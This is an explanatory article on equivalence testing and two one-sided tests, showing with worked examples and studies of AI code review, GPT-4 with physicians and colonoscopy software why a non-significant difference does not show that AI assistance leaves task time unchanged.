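# Equivalence testing and the claim that AI assistance does not slow people down

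## The claim that AI does not slow people down, and the statistics needed to test it

Equivalence testing is a group of statistical methods for showing that two conditions differ by too little to matter. The more familiar significance test instead gives researchers grounds for saying that a difference exists. This distinction matters when researchers measure how AI assistance affects the time people take. They typically assign some participants at random to do a task with an AI tool (the AI group) and others to do it without one (the control group), then compare the groups' average completion times. If the p-value is above 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a difference "statistically significant", they report that AI did not slow people down. That conclusion does not follow, because a trial can miss a real slowdown if it has too few participants or if completion times vary a great deal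 from person to person. The p-value alone does not show whether the trial missed a slowdown or there was none.

Some otherwise careful studies of AI tools treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, describe two randomized trials at Meta of a tool that drafts code changes in response to reviewers' comments. In the later trial, three measures of review time rose by between 0.26% and 1.24%, with p-values from .66 to .86, and they concluded that the new design "did not have any regressions" in review time. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, found no significant difference in editing time between emergency clinicians' notes with and without an AI scribe (p = .349), and wrote that the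 scribe brought its benefits "without altering active editing time per note". The same inference is common in economics. Jack Fitzgerald, in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, found that among abstracts in top economics journals that report a non-significant finding, over 72% present it as the absence of any meaningful relationship.

Effects on time deserve extra care because they often determine whether people keep a tool. In the first of the Meta trials, reviewers who saw the AI's suggested fixes took over 5% longer because they felt responsible for checking the suggestions as well as their colleagues' code. Meta withdrew the tool until its engineers had changed the display to collapse the fixes for reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI assistance for fact-checking, and human raters spent longer per task with every form. Such assistance could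 make each judgement more accurate but leave an organisation with fewer judgements per day, which may be reason enough to drop it.

Asking people whether AI slowed them down is a poor substitute for timing them. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, reported by TIME, software developers estimated that AI had made them 20% faster, but measurements showed they were about 20% slower. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) used a hidden timer with 1,001 participants and found that people also overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks.

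### Three claims that sound alike

"AI does not slow people down" can mean any of the following:

- The times are the same: the true difference is exactly zero.
- AI is not slower at all: the true difference is zero or negative, so AI may save time but never costs any on average.
- AI is not slower by more than a stated amount: the true difference is below, say, 3 minutes.

The true difference is the average difference in time, AI minus control, that researchers would find if they could time everyone in the population they are studying under both conditions. A positive difference means people are slower with AI on average. A trial gives only an observed difference, based on the people who took part, and repeating it with other people would give a somewhat different result.

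Because of this variation, a study cannot show that the true difference is exactly zero. As Daniël Lakens explains in a textbook chapter, *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, the observed difference will be slightly above or below zero even when the true difference is zero. The same data would then fit a true difference of a few seconds about equally well. Adding participants narrows the range of true differences that fit the data, but no finite number of participants narrows it to a single value.

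The claim that AI does not slow people down at all is hard to support if AI makes no difference, because data consistent with no difference will almost always be consistent with a slight slowdown too. Researchers can support the claim only when AI saves enough time for their data to rule out any slowdown. That result is a statistically significant speedup, so a non-significant difference can never support the claim.

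Once researchers name the smallest slowdown that matters, they no longer have to rule out every slowdown above zero. A sufficiently precise trial can rule out slowdowns of 3 minutes or more even if it cannot rule out one of 3 seconds. Lakens traces the idea to the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 proposed testing whether two averages differ by more than "the smallest difference of practical interest". This amount is usually called the margin. Researchers have to set it before they see the data, because afterwards they could pick one that their result satisfies.

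### One invented trial at two sizes

Suppose researchers run two trials that time people on the same office task, one with 20 people per group and the other with 200. In both trials, the control group takes 30.0 minutes on average and the AI group 30.6, so the observed difference is +0.6 minutes and the time ratio (time with AI divided by time without) is 1.02. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically fall from their group's average, is 10 minutes in every group. Any differences between the two trials below therefore come only from the number of people.

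A significance test starts from a hypothesis about the true difference, called the null hypothesis, which is normally that the difference is zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that zero is only the customary choice and that researchers can test a difference of any other size in the same way. Equivalence testing uses null hypotheses with differences other than zero.

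Whether +0.6 minutes is far from zero depends on how much the observed difference would vary from one run of the trial to the next, through the luck of who took part and who landed in which group. The standard error measures this variation. For two groups with a common standard deviation, it equals the standard deviation multiplied by √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups:

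- with 20 per group, 10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 3.16 minutes
- with 200 per group, 10 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 1.0 minutes

Individuals vary as much in the large trial as in the small one, but averages over more individuals vary less from trial to trial. The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so having ten times as many people reduces it by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

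The observed difference is therefore 0.19 standard errors from zero in the small trial (0.6 divided by 3.16) and 0.6 in the large one. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. It is about 0.85 in the small trial and 0.55 in the large one, both far above 0.05. The trial with less information has the larger p-value, which suggests that a large p-value does not measure how well a study has established the absence of a difference.

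A p-value of 0.85 also does not mean there is an 85% chance that AI makes no difference. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability that it is true. Statistical training only partly prevents this mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret such results. In one study, only 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

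The 0.05 threshold is itself a convention. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (American Statistical Association, 2016), Wasserstein and Lazar repeat the statistician George Cobb's complaint that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists use it because their colleges taught it.

### Errors, power and the confidence interval

Researchers make a type I error, or false alarm, when they reject the null hypothesis although the true difference is zero. They make a type II error, or miss, when they fail to reject it although a difference exists. The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of false alarms, but only over the long run. Among many trials of tools that make no difference to time, about 5% will produce a p-value of 0.05 or less. Someone who reads a non-significant difference as proof that AI did not slow people down risks a miss, and the threshold does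 not limit how often misses occur.

Power is the probability that a trial will detect a true difference of a given size, and it is higher for large differences than for small ones. With 20 people per group, the observed difference has to reach about 6.4 minutes, more than a fifth of the control group's average, for the p-value to fall to 0.05. If AI truly slowed people by 3 minutes, or 10%, such a trial would detect it only about 15% of the time. It would miss even a true 6-minute slowdown more than half the time. With 200 people per group, an observed difference of about 2.0 minutes is enough, and the power to detect a true 3-minute slowdown rises to about 85%.

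Power describes a study's design before data are collected. Greenland and colleagues caution against using it to interpret a finished result and recommend an interval estimate instead, which shows the range of effects compatible with the data.

A 95% confidence interval contains every possible true difference that gives a p-value above 0.05 when tested in place of zero. For example, the observed difference of +0.6 minutes is 4.4 minutes below a 5-minute slowdown. In the small trial, that gap is 1.4 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.17, so the trial has not ruled out a 5-minute slowdown. In the large trial, the same gap is 4.4 standard errors and the p-value is far below 0.001, so we can reject a slowdown of that size. We don't have to test every value separately, because the interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the observed difference. The multiplier is 2.02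 in the small trial and 1.97 in the large one, because a smaller sample also gives a rougher estimate of the standard deviation.

| | 20 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed difference | +0.6 min | +0.6 min |
| Standard error | 3.16 min | 1.0 min |
| p-value for zero difference | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Power to detect a true 3-minute slowdown | about 15% | about 85% |
| 95% confidence interval | −5.8 to +7.0 min | −1.4 to +2.6 min |

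The interval contains the values of the true difference that the data have not ruled out at the chosen error rate. As a share of the control group's 30 minutes, the small trial's interval runs from AI making people 19% faster to AI making them 23% slower. The large trial's interval runs from about 5% faster to 9% slower. Differences near +0.6 minutes fit the data best, and the fit worsens toward either end. If researchers computed such intervals in a long series of trials, and their assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading this as a 95% probability that any one published interval contains it.

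Both intervals include zero, but they also include slowdowns of 1 and 2 minutes, so neither trial shows that the times are the same or that AI is not slower at all. Even if the small trial had observed a difference of exactly zero, its interval would have run from −6.4 to +6.4 minutes. The large trial's interval stops at +2.6, so its data rule out a slowdown of 3 minutes, while the small trial's data cannot rule out even 6 minutes. If the researchers had named 2 minutes as the smallest slowdown that would matter, the large trial's data could not have ruled that out either. The standard procedure for equivalence, called two one-sided tests, makes this kind of comparison formally.

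## What a non-significant difference shows

Researchers who go from "no significant difference" to "no slowdown" are relying on a short argument, usually without writing it out:

1. If AI slowed people down, the trial would have detected it.
2. The trial detected no slowdown.
3. So AI does not slow people down.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but the first, that the trial would have detected a slowdown if there were one, is often false. The invented office trial, with 20 people per group, would probably have missed a 3-minute slowdown, because it had only about a 15% chance of detecting one.

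No trial strictly satisfies the premise as worded, because the premise does not specify the size of the slowdown, and every trial is likely to miss one that is small enough. A defensible version would be "if AI slowed people down by 3 minutes or more, the trial would very probably have detected it", which is reasonable with 200 people per group, where the power is about 85%. The conclusion must then be limited to "AI probably does not slow people down by 3 minutes or more".

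Readers can also easily misread "detected no slowdown", because a non-significant difference can still be large. In the small trial, even an observed slowdown of 6 minutes would not have been statistically significant.

The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland gave the standard warning about non-significant results in a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". They objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference. The word implies that the researchers have shown there is no difference, when usually they have only failed to find evidence of one.

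The slogan needs qualifying, because failing to find something is evidence of its absence when the search was likely to succeed. Someone who glances around a small flat and sees no piano can conclude that there isn't one, but could easily miss a lost contact lens. In a trial, the strength of this evidence depends on how much more often a non-significant result occurs when AI makes no difference than when it slows people down.

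### Why a larger p-value is not better evidence of equal times

For the invented trials, we can calculate how often p-values of different sizes would occur in each case:

| | 20 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|
| p above 0.05 if AI makes no difference | 95% | 95% |
| p above 0.05 if AI adds 3 minutes | about 85% | about 15% |
| p above 0.5 if AI makes no difference | 50% | 50% |
| p above 0.5 if AI adds 3 minutes | about 34% | about 1% |

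How strongly a non-significant result counts against a slowdown depends on the size of the trial. In the small trial, such a result is almost as common when AI adds 3 minutes as when it adds nothing, so it barely helps us tell the two apart. Even a p-value above 0.5 is only about one and a half times as likely when AI adds nothing as when it adds 3 minutes. In the large trial, a p-value above 0.5 is about fifty times as likely when AI adds nothing, so it is strong evidence against a 3-minute slowdown.

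When the true difference is zero, all p-values are equally likely, so a p-value of 0.85 is no more typical of a tool that adds no time than a p-value of 0.30. A p-value can be large either because the observed difference is small or because its standard error is large, so the result with the higher p-value is not necessarily closer to "no difference".

A small or noisy study is more likely to find no significant difference, even if AI does slow people down. Suppose the AI group takes 3 minutes longer than the control group, and the standard deviation is 10 minutes. With 200 people per group, the p-value is about 0.003, and the researchers report a slowdown. With 20 per group, it is about 0.35, and they report that AI made no significant difference to time. If careless timing or a mix of short and long tasks doubles the standard deviation to 20 minutes, the observed slowdown in the smaller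 study has to reach almost 13 minutes, more than 40% of the control group's average, to be significant.

A significance test guards against claiming an effect on weak evidence, because noise makes a real effect harder to detect. That safeguard fails when researchers want to show that a tool has no effect, since noise makes a non-significant result more likely. A company that wanted to advertise that its assistant doesn't slow people down would have the best chance of a non-significant result if it recruited few people and measured their speed imprecisely.

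### Power calculated from the result

Some researchers try to defend the argument by calculating power after the trial. They assume that the observed difference is the true one and work out how often a trial of the same size would give a significant result. Statisticians call this observed power. John Hoenig and Dennis Heisey showed in *The Abuse of Power* (2001) that it adds no information, because the p-value determines it. For the usual two-sided test, a p-value of exactly 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power. The small office trial (p = 0.85) has an observed power of about 5%, and the large one (p = 0.55) about 9%.

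Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power of roughly 50% or less, and reporting that figure only repeats that the result was not significant. Using it to judge the evidence for "no slowdown" is misleading. A non-significant result is more convincing when properly calculated power is high, but observed power is highest for the non-significant results with the smallest p-values. A trial with p = 0.06 would have an observed power of about 47%, so it would look like much better evidence of equal times than one with p = 0.85, even though it came closer to showing a difference.

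### Two trials of GPT-4 with physicians

Two randomized trials with many of the same investigators show what a confidence interval adds to the p-value. Both tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Newer models have long since overtaken it, so the results are weak evidence about current tools.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. The median time per case was 519 seconds with GPT-4 and 565 without. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, the physicians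 with GPT-4 were an estimated 82 seconds faster per case, with a 95% confidence interval from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower.

The paper reports two p-values for this difference, .20 in the text and .15 in a table. The confidence interval supports the one in the table. It is 226 seconds wide, and a 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 58 seconds. The observed difference is then 1.42 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about .155. The difference is non-significant at the .05 level with either reported value, but the same check works for most papers that report an interval.

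The upper end of the interval is a slowdown of 31 seconds per case, about 5% of the control group's median, and the data rule out slowdowns much larger than that. Testing against a slowdown of a full minute, for example, would give a p-value of about .01. At the lower end, the data are compatible with GPT-4 saving more than three minutes per case. "No difference" would be a poor summary of that range. Goh and colleagues wrote instead that their data "did not confirm any differences" in time, and that it would take much larger samples to find out whether experienced users save any.

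The researchers chose the number of physicians to detect a difference in diagnostic scores, and the trial had little power to detect a difference in time. With a standard error of 58 seconds, it had only about an 18% chance of finding a true one-minute slowdown statistically significant. The trial is still informative about slowdowns, because the observed difference was far enough on the fast side of zero that the confidence interval excludes a one-minute slowdown.

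The trial's subgroups show that noisier data can produce a larger p-value even when the difference is about the same. Among attending physicians, who have finished their training, the difference was −73 seconds (−204 to +58, p = .26). Among residents, who are still in training, it was −76 seconds, but with a much wider interval (−284 to +131, p = .45). Despite the larger p-value, the residents' data are weaker evidence that GPT-4 did not slow them down, because their interval includes slowdowns of up to 131 seconds, 23% of their control group's median, compared with 58 seconds for attendings.

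The other trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), did find a slowdown. In it, 92 physicians said what they would do next for patients in up to five cases, often with no single right answer. For example, the choice between biopsying a lung nodule found by chance and waiting to scan again depends partly on whether the patient is likely to come back. Physicians with GPT-4 took 119 seconds longer per case (17 to 221, p = .022). That is about 17% longer than the control group's average of 690 seconds, and the data are compatible with a slowdown of 3% to 32%. The extra time may have been worth it, since the GPT-4 group scored 6.5 percentage points higher. Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting the model may have worked as a "time out" in which physicians thought more about the patient's circumstances.

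This team calculated in advance that 84 physicians would give more than 80% power for time as well as scores. But they based the calculation on just 13 cases completed by three people, which is little data for estimating how much times vary.

The upper limit of the diagnostic trial's interval is +31 seconds, and the management trial's best estimate is almost four times that. The results are compatible because a confidence interval accounts for chance variation in who took part, but not for the effect of giving them different work. If we treat the trials as independent, the two effects differ by about 201 seconds, with an interval from roughly 49 to 353, which is more than chance would easily produce. The kind of task is the obvious explanation, though the trials also differed in other ways. Whatever the reason, a reader who took the diagnostic result to mean "GPT-4 does not slow physicians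 down" would have been wrong about the management cases.

### Colonoscopy: a claim that the interval might support

Colonoscopy has a much longer record of timed AI trials. The endoscopist passes a camera to the far end of the colon and then slowly withdraws it, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software draws boxes around suspicious spots on the live image. Checking those boxes could lengthen the withdrawal and therefore the whole examination.

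In *Efficacy of Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia in a Randomized Trial* (2020), Repici, Badalamenti and colleagues tested such a system on 685 patients at three Italian centres. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. They timed the withdrawal with a stopwatch, which they paused for washing and for treatment such as polyp removal. According to the abstract, withdrawal took an average of 417 seconds with the software (standard deviation 101) and 435 without it (standard deviation 149), with P = .1. The paper concludes that the software improved detection "without increasing withdrawal time", and later refers to "the equivalence in withdrawal time".

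A p-value of .1 cannot support either statement. The paper prints no interval for the difference, but we can calculate one from the means, standard deviations and group sizes (341 and 344 patients):

- difference: 417 − 435 = −18 seconds
- standard error: √(101²/341 + 149²/344) = 9.7 seconds
- 95% confidence interval: −18 ± 1.96 × 9.7, or about −37 to +1 seconds

These figures imply a p-value of about .06 rather than .1. More importantly, they exclude any slowdown of more than about a second, which supports "without increasing withdrawal time" well. They support "equivalence" less well, if that means equal times, because the software could have saved up to 37 seconds.

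The paper contradicts itself about which group was faster. Its abstract gives the average inspection time as 417 seconds with the software and 435 without, or 6.95 and 7.25 minutes. Its table of patient characteristics gives 7.3 with the software and 7.0 without, labelled as seconds, though they must be minutes. The table therefore seems to contain the same two averages with the groups swapped. If the table is right, the software added 18 seconds, the interval runs from about −1 to +37, and the data are compatible with a slowdown of almost 9%. *The effectiveness of real-time computer-aided and quality control systems in colorectal adenoma*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Aslam, Bano and colleagues, lists the abstract's version, but its figures may come from the abstract, so it does not show which version is right.

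The p-value is the same in both versions. A two-sided test ignores the direction of the difference, so the result would be "no significant difference" whether AI made people 18 seconds faster or 18 seconds slower. Anyone who based the claim on the p-value would have had no reason to notice the swap. The interval supports the claim well if the abstract is right, but doesn't support it if the table is right.

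Repici and colleagues were more careful about detection than about time. Before the trial, they set 10 percentage points as the largest loss in the detection rate they would accept, and they recruited enough patients to rule out a loss that large. For time, they relied on the ordinary test for a difference.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

In later and larger studies, detection software usually adds a little time. Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems*, followed 3,047 patients in Korea. Inspection took 7.1 minutes on average without software and 7.6 minutes with either of two systems (P < .001). The printed standard deviations give an interval of roughly 18 to 42 seconds around that half-minute difference for each system. One system raised false alarms about five times as often as the other, yet the slowdown was the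 same. Only the system with fewer false alarms improved the adenoma detection rate.

In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026) report that they "did not see an increase" in withdrawal time in a randomized trial of 914 patients in Germany. Excluding time spent on interventions, the difference was +0.09 minutes (interval −0.37 to +0.53, p = .691). The interval extends to a slowdown of 32 seconds, about 8% of the control group's median, and so includes the half-minute slowdown that Chung and colleagues observed. The p-value is roughly ten times the one implied by the Italian trial's figures, but that does not make the German trial better evidence of no slowdown.

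Pooling trials in a meta-analysis gives narrower intervals. Shiha, Oka and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence–assisted colonoscopy for adenoma and polyp detection*, combined 12 randomized trials. In the 11 that reported withdrawal time without biopsies, the software added an average of 0.22 minutes (0.10 to 0.33). Hassan and Repici (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, used 21 trials and found that it added 0.47 minutes of inspection (0.23 to 0.72). Repici, who was also lead author of the Italian trial, had denied such an increase in the 2020 paper.

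The largest of these reviews, *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* by Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, covered 44 trials with 36,201 procedures. Total withdrawal time, which includes time spent removing polyps, rose by 0.53 minutes (0.30 to 0.77). Inspection time alone rose by 0.31 minutes (0.14 to 0.48), according to a summary by 2 Minute Medicine (2024). A meta-analysis abstract on an Italian gastroenterology site, EBGH's *ma lintellgenza artificiale migliora o no la detection rate degli adenomi* (2024), gives a smaller estimate of 0.15 minutes (0.04 to 0.25).

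In seconds, the results for time without interventions look like this:

| Source | Difference with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues, abstract | −18 s | −37 to +1 |
| Repici and colleagues, table | +18 s | −1 to +37 |
| Chung and colleagues, either system | +30 s | about +18 to +42 |
| Lux and colleagues | +5 s | −22 to +32 |
| Shiha and colleagues, 11 trials | +13 s | +6 to +20 |
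| Hassan and Repici, 21 trials | +28 s | +14 to +43 |
| Soleymanjahi and colleagues, 44 trials in all | +19 s | +8 to +29 |

The meta-analyses share many of their trials, so they are not independent evidence. The trials' results also vary by more than chance would explain, which makes the pooled figure an average over different systems and clinics. Still, each pooled interval lies entirely above zero. Detection software seems to add between 10 and 30 seconds of inspection time on average, or a few percent.

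The table's version of the Italian result fits this pattern better than the abstract's. This is only weak evidence that the table is right, because Aslam and colleagues list another trial of detection software in which withdrawal was about half a minute shorter with AI.

The statistical test shows that there is a slowdown, but not whether 10 to 30 seconds matters. Shiha and colleagues call the increase "negligible" and Soleymanjahi and colleagues call it "minimal". They may well be right, given how many more adenomas endoscopists find with the software, but that judgement depends on a margin for how much extra time is acceptable.

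These estimates leave out systems that monitor the quality of the examination, such as by warning endoscopists when they withdraw the camera too quickly. Cold, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) pooled six trials of such systems in *Computer-aided quality assurance versus standard colonoscopy* and found that withdrawal took 0.64 minutes longer (0.04 to 1.24). Five of the six used a speed warning, so the designers largely intended the extra time, which may help endoscopists find adenomas. In the 31,780 colonoscopies analysed in *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection* (2026), each additional minute was associated with 14% higher odds of finding an adenoma, although part of that association may arise because dealing with adenomas takes time.

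A review that combines detection software with quality-control systems cannot show how much detection software alone slows withdrawal. Aslam and colleagues combined them and found significantly longer withdrawal with AI (P < .0001). In one quality-control trial in their table, withdrawal averaged 6.38 minutes with AI and 4.76 without, a far larger gap than detection software usually produces. Even so, they concluded that there was "no noticeable worsening of withdrawal times", again without a margin to justify treating the slowdown as too small to matter.

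### Counting non-significant studies

Reviewers who do not pool results sometimes count them instead. In *Beyond White-Light Colonoscopy*, Spataru, Popescu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies that combined techniques for finding adenomas, many of them with AI. They report that withdrawal time did not differ significantly in five studies, while in another, adding detection software lengthened it by nearly a minute. They do not conclude that the techniques add no time, and they describe the evidence on extra time as limited. When discussing adenoma detection, they also warn that a non-significant result "does not demonstrate equivalence". But a reader who sees five studies with no significant difference and one with an increase may well conclude that the techniques add no time.

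The count of significant and non-significant results would mean little even if all six studies had tested the same AI tool. If six office trials with 20 people per group tested a tool that adds 3 minutes to a 30-minute task, each trial would have about a 15% chance of a significant result. At least five of the six would be non-significant about 78% of the time, so we should expect most of the trials to find no significant difference even though the tool slows people down by 10%.

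More trials of the same size make the count more misleading. Of twenty such trials, about seventeen will be non-significant, and a majority almost certainly will be. Together, the twenty trials include 400 people per group. If the researchers pooled the data, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 minutes, and they would detect the 3-minute slowdown about 99% of the time. Counting ignores the size and direction of each result and records only whether it was significant, which results from small trials seldom are. Five non-significant trials that each observed a slowdown of 2 or 3 minutes would count as five votes for no slowdown, even though together they suggest that there is one.

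Pooling studies does not help if researchers still treat a non-significant p-value as evidence of no difference. *Integration of Endocuff‐Assisted and Computer‐Aided Colonoscopy*, a 2026 meta-analysis, examined detection software used together with a cuff that fits over the tip of the colonoscope. Compared with standard colonoscopy, the combination added 0.29 minutes to withdrawal (p = .60), and the paper calls the times "comparable". Shiha and colleagues had found that software alone added 0.34 minutes to total withdrawal time, and called withdrawal "significantly longer". The two estimates differ by 3 seconds, but the verdicts differ because the cuff estimate is less precise. Its interval runs from −0.79 to +1.37 minutes, so "comparable" could mean anything from saving 47 seconds per patient to losing 82.

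## How the two one-sided tests work

Drug regulators faced this problem decades before researchers timed people using AI. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug usually has to show that it is bioequivalent to the original, meaning that patients absorb about the same amount of the drug at about the same rate. *Bioequivalence*, a short history of the subject, traces public concern to reports in the early 1970s of poisoning from digoxin, a heart drug. A British company had changed how it made its digoxin tablets, and patients unexpectedly absorbed more of the drug. A copy that delivers too little is also dangerous, so regulators needed evidence against a large difference in either direction. Two one-sided tests (TOST) eventually became the usual way to provide that evidence.

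### The rule that TOST replaced

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first used the 80/20 rule, which let a company declare two products equivalent if the difference between them was not statistically significant and the study had at least 80% power to detect a 20% difference. *History lessons*, a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, says the FDA introduced the rule after a workshop in December 1971. The FDA applied it until 1992, according to a reply in a thread that jag009 (2019) started on the same forum.

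The power requirement guards against studies too small to detect a difference. It also avoids the circularity of observed power, because it uses a fixed difference of 20% rather than the difference the study found.

The rule still fails, as the FDA statistician Donald Schuirmann showed. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, imagines two small studies in which a difference of 20 units would matter. Both observe a difference of 10 units, but the standard error is 6 in one study and 2 in the other:

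- With a standard error of 6, the observed difference is 1.67 standard errors from zero. That is not significant in a study this small, and the estimated power is above 80%, so the products pass as equivalent.
- With a standard error of 2, the same difference is 5 standard errors from zero. That is highly significant, so the products fail.

The second study is much better evidence that the difference is below 20. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5 to 14.5, while the first study's runs from about −3.4 to 23.4, which includes differences large enough to matter. Yet the products pass under the rule in the first study and fail in the second.

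The same problem would arise in the invented office trial, in which people took 30.0 minutes without AI and 30.6 with it. Suppose the researchers would declare the times equivalent if the difference was not statistically significant and the trial had at least 80% power to detect a 3-minute slowdown. With 200 people per group, the power would be about 85% and the p-value 0.55, so they could declare equivalence. With 5,000 per group and the same averages, the standard error would be 0.2 minutes and the p-value 0.003, so they could no longer do so, even though the data would now rule out any slowdown longer than a minute.

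The 80/20 rule's maximum rate of wrongly declaring equivalence also depends on the size of the study. It is about 6% in a study with 12 people who each take both products and about 12% in one with around 100, and it approaches 20% as studies grow. Schuirmann reports that many users thought the maximum was 5%, because they tested for a difference at the 0.05 level, while others thought it was 20%, because they required 80% power.

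If a study turns out more precise than its designers planned, the error rate drops toward zero, but this happens because products fail over detectable differences that are too small to matter. In Schuirmann's most precise example, two products that truly differed by 60% of the margin would almost never pass.

### The procedure, step by step

TOST reverses the starting assumption. Researchers begin by supposing that the difference is large enough to matter, and they conclude equivalence only if the data reject that. For the office trial, suppose they have good reasons for a margin of 3 minutes. They then proceed as follows:

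1. Write down two null hypotheses. One is that AI speeds people up by 3 minutes or more (a true difference of −3 or below). The other is that AI slows them down by 3 minutes or more (a true difference of +3 or above).
2. Calculate a t statistic for each, which is the distance from the observed difference to that edge of the margin, in standard errors:
   - against the speedup, t = (observed difference + 3) / standard error
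   - against the slowdown, t = (observed difference − 3) / standard error
3. Convert each t statistic to a one-sided p-value.
4. Conclude that the times are equivalent, within 3 minutes, only if both p-values are below 0.05.
5. Report the larger p-value. If that one is below 0.05, the other must be too.

Both are ordinary t tests, except that one subtracts −3 from the observed difference and the other subtracts +3, instead of zero. They are one-sided because only a difference well below +3 is evidence against a slowdown of 3 minutes or more, and only a difference well above −3 is evidence against a speedup of that size.

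With 200 people per group, the standard error is 1.0 minute:

- against the speedup, t = (0.6 + 3) / 1.0 = 3.6, and p is about 0.0002
- against the slowdown, t = (0.6 − 3) / 1.0 = −2.4, and p is about 0.008

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the researchers can conclude that the times are equivalent within 3 minutes (p = 0.008). If AI added exactly 3 minutes, a trial of this size would produce a difference of 0.6 minutes or less only about 0.8% of the time. That result would be even rarer if AI added more than 3 minutes, so a test at the edge of the margin also covers every larger slowdown.

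With 20 people per group, the standard error is 3.16 minutes, and the t statistics shrink to 1.14 and −0.76. The p-values are about 0.13 and 0.23, so neither hypothesis can be rejected. The trial therefore doesn't support a claim of equivalence, even though the ordinary test for a difference gives a p-value of 0.85.

No observed difference would have let the small trial pass. To reject both hypotheses, the observed difference has to be at least 1.69 standard errors, or 5.3 minutes, inside each edge of the margin, but even a difference of zero is only 3 minutes from each edge. Schuirmann considers this appropriate, because an estimate this imprecise cannot reliably show whether the true difference is inside the margin.

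TOST removes a company's incentive to run a small trial of its assistant with poorly measured task times, because such a trial has almost no chance of showing equivalence.

In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) works through the same calculation with data from psychology. An earlier study had found that people judged others' behaviour more harshly after looking at organic food. In a replication, the average judgement on a 7-point scale was 5.25 among 95 people in the control group and 5.22 among 89 who saw organic food. With a margin of 0.384 points, the t statistics were 3.14 and −2.69, and the larger p-value was .004. The test therefore rejected effects of 0.384 points or more, a conclusion that a non-significant difference alone would not have supported.

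Lakens recommends Welch's t test when the groups differ in size. This test does not assume that the two groups vary equally, which matters if AI changes how much completion times vary as well as their average. TOST needs only an estimate of the difference, its standard error and the appropriate t distribution, so researchers can also use it when each person works under both conditions, as in most drug studies, or when they have adjusted the estimate for differences between tasks.

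### Why two tests need no correction

Running several tests usually raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers run two independent tests at the 5% level and claim an effect when either is significant, they will be wrong almost 10% of the time when no effect exists. They often compensate by using a stricter threshold for each test.

TOST is different because it requires both tests to succeed. Suppose AI really slows people down by exactly 3 minutes. The researchers can wrongly conclude equivalence only if they reject the hypothesis of a 3-minute slowdown, which happens at most 5% of the time. They must also reject a 3-minute speedup, which cannot make the mistake more likely. The same reasoning applies if AI speeds people up by 3 minutes. Since AI can't do both, the overall risk is at most 5%.

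Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and the rule holds more widely. Berger and Senn (2014) discuss it in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, a debate on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog. In the comments, Mayo asks about a job candidate who must pass tests in both philosophy and statistics. Using two tests does not raise the risk of hiring someone who is weak in both subjects, because the examiners hire that candidate only if both tests are wrong, which cannot happen more often than either test alone is wrong. Mayo concludes that the 5% limit still holds.

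### The 90% confidence interval

Researchers can get the same result from a confidence interval, concluding equivalence if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. For the large office trial, the interval runs from −1.05 to +2.25 minutes, within the margin of −3 to +3. For the small one, it runs from −4.7 to +5.9 minutes and extends past both limits.

A 5% test goes with a 90% interval because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on its own side, and a 90% interval leaves out 5% at each end. A 95% interval would leave out only 2.5% at each end. With 200 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects a 3-minute slowdown when the observed difference is more than 1.65 standard errors below +3. This happens exactly when the upper end of the 90% interval, which is the observed difference plus 1.65 standard errors, is below +3. The lower end works the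 same way. In general, if each test uses a threshold of α, the matching interval has a level of 1 − 2α.

With a 90% interval, the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is at most 5%, not 10%. The interval lies entirely below the true difference 5% of the time and entirely above it 5% of the time. If the true difference is +3 minutes, only an interval entirely below it can fall inside the margin and lead to a wrong declaration of equivalence.

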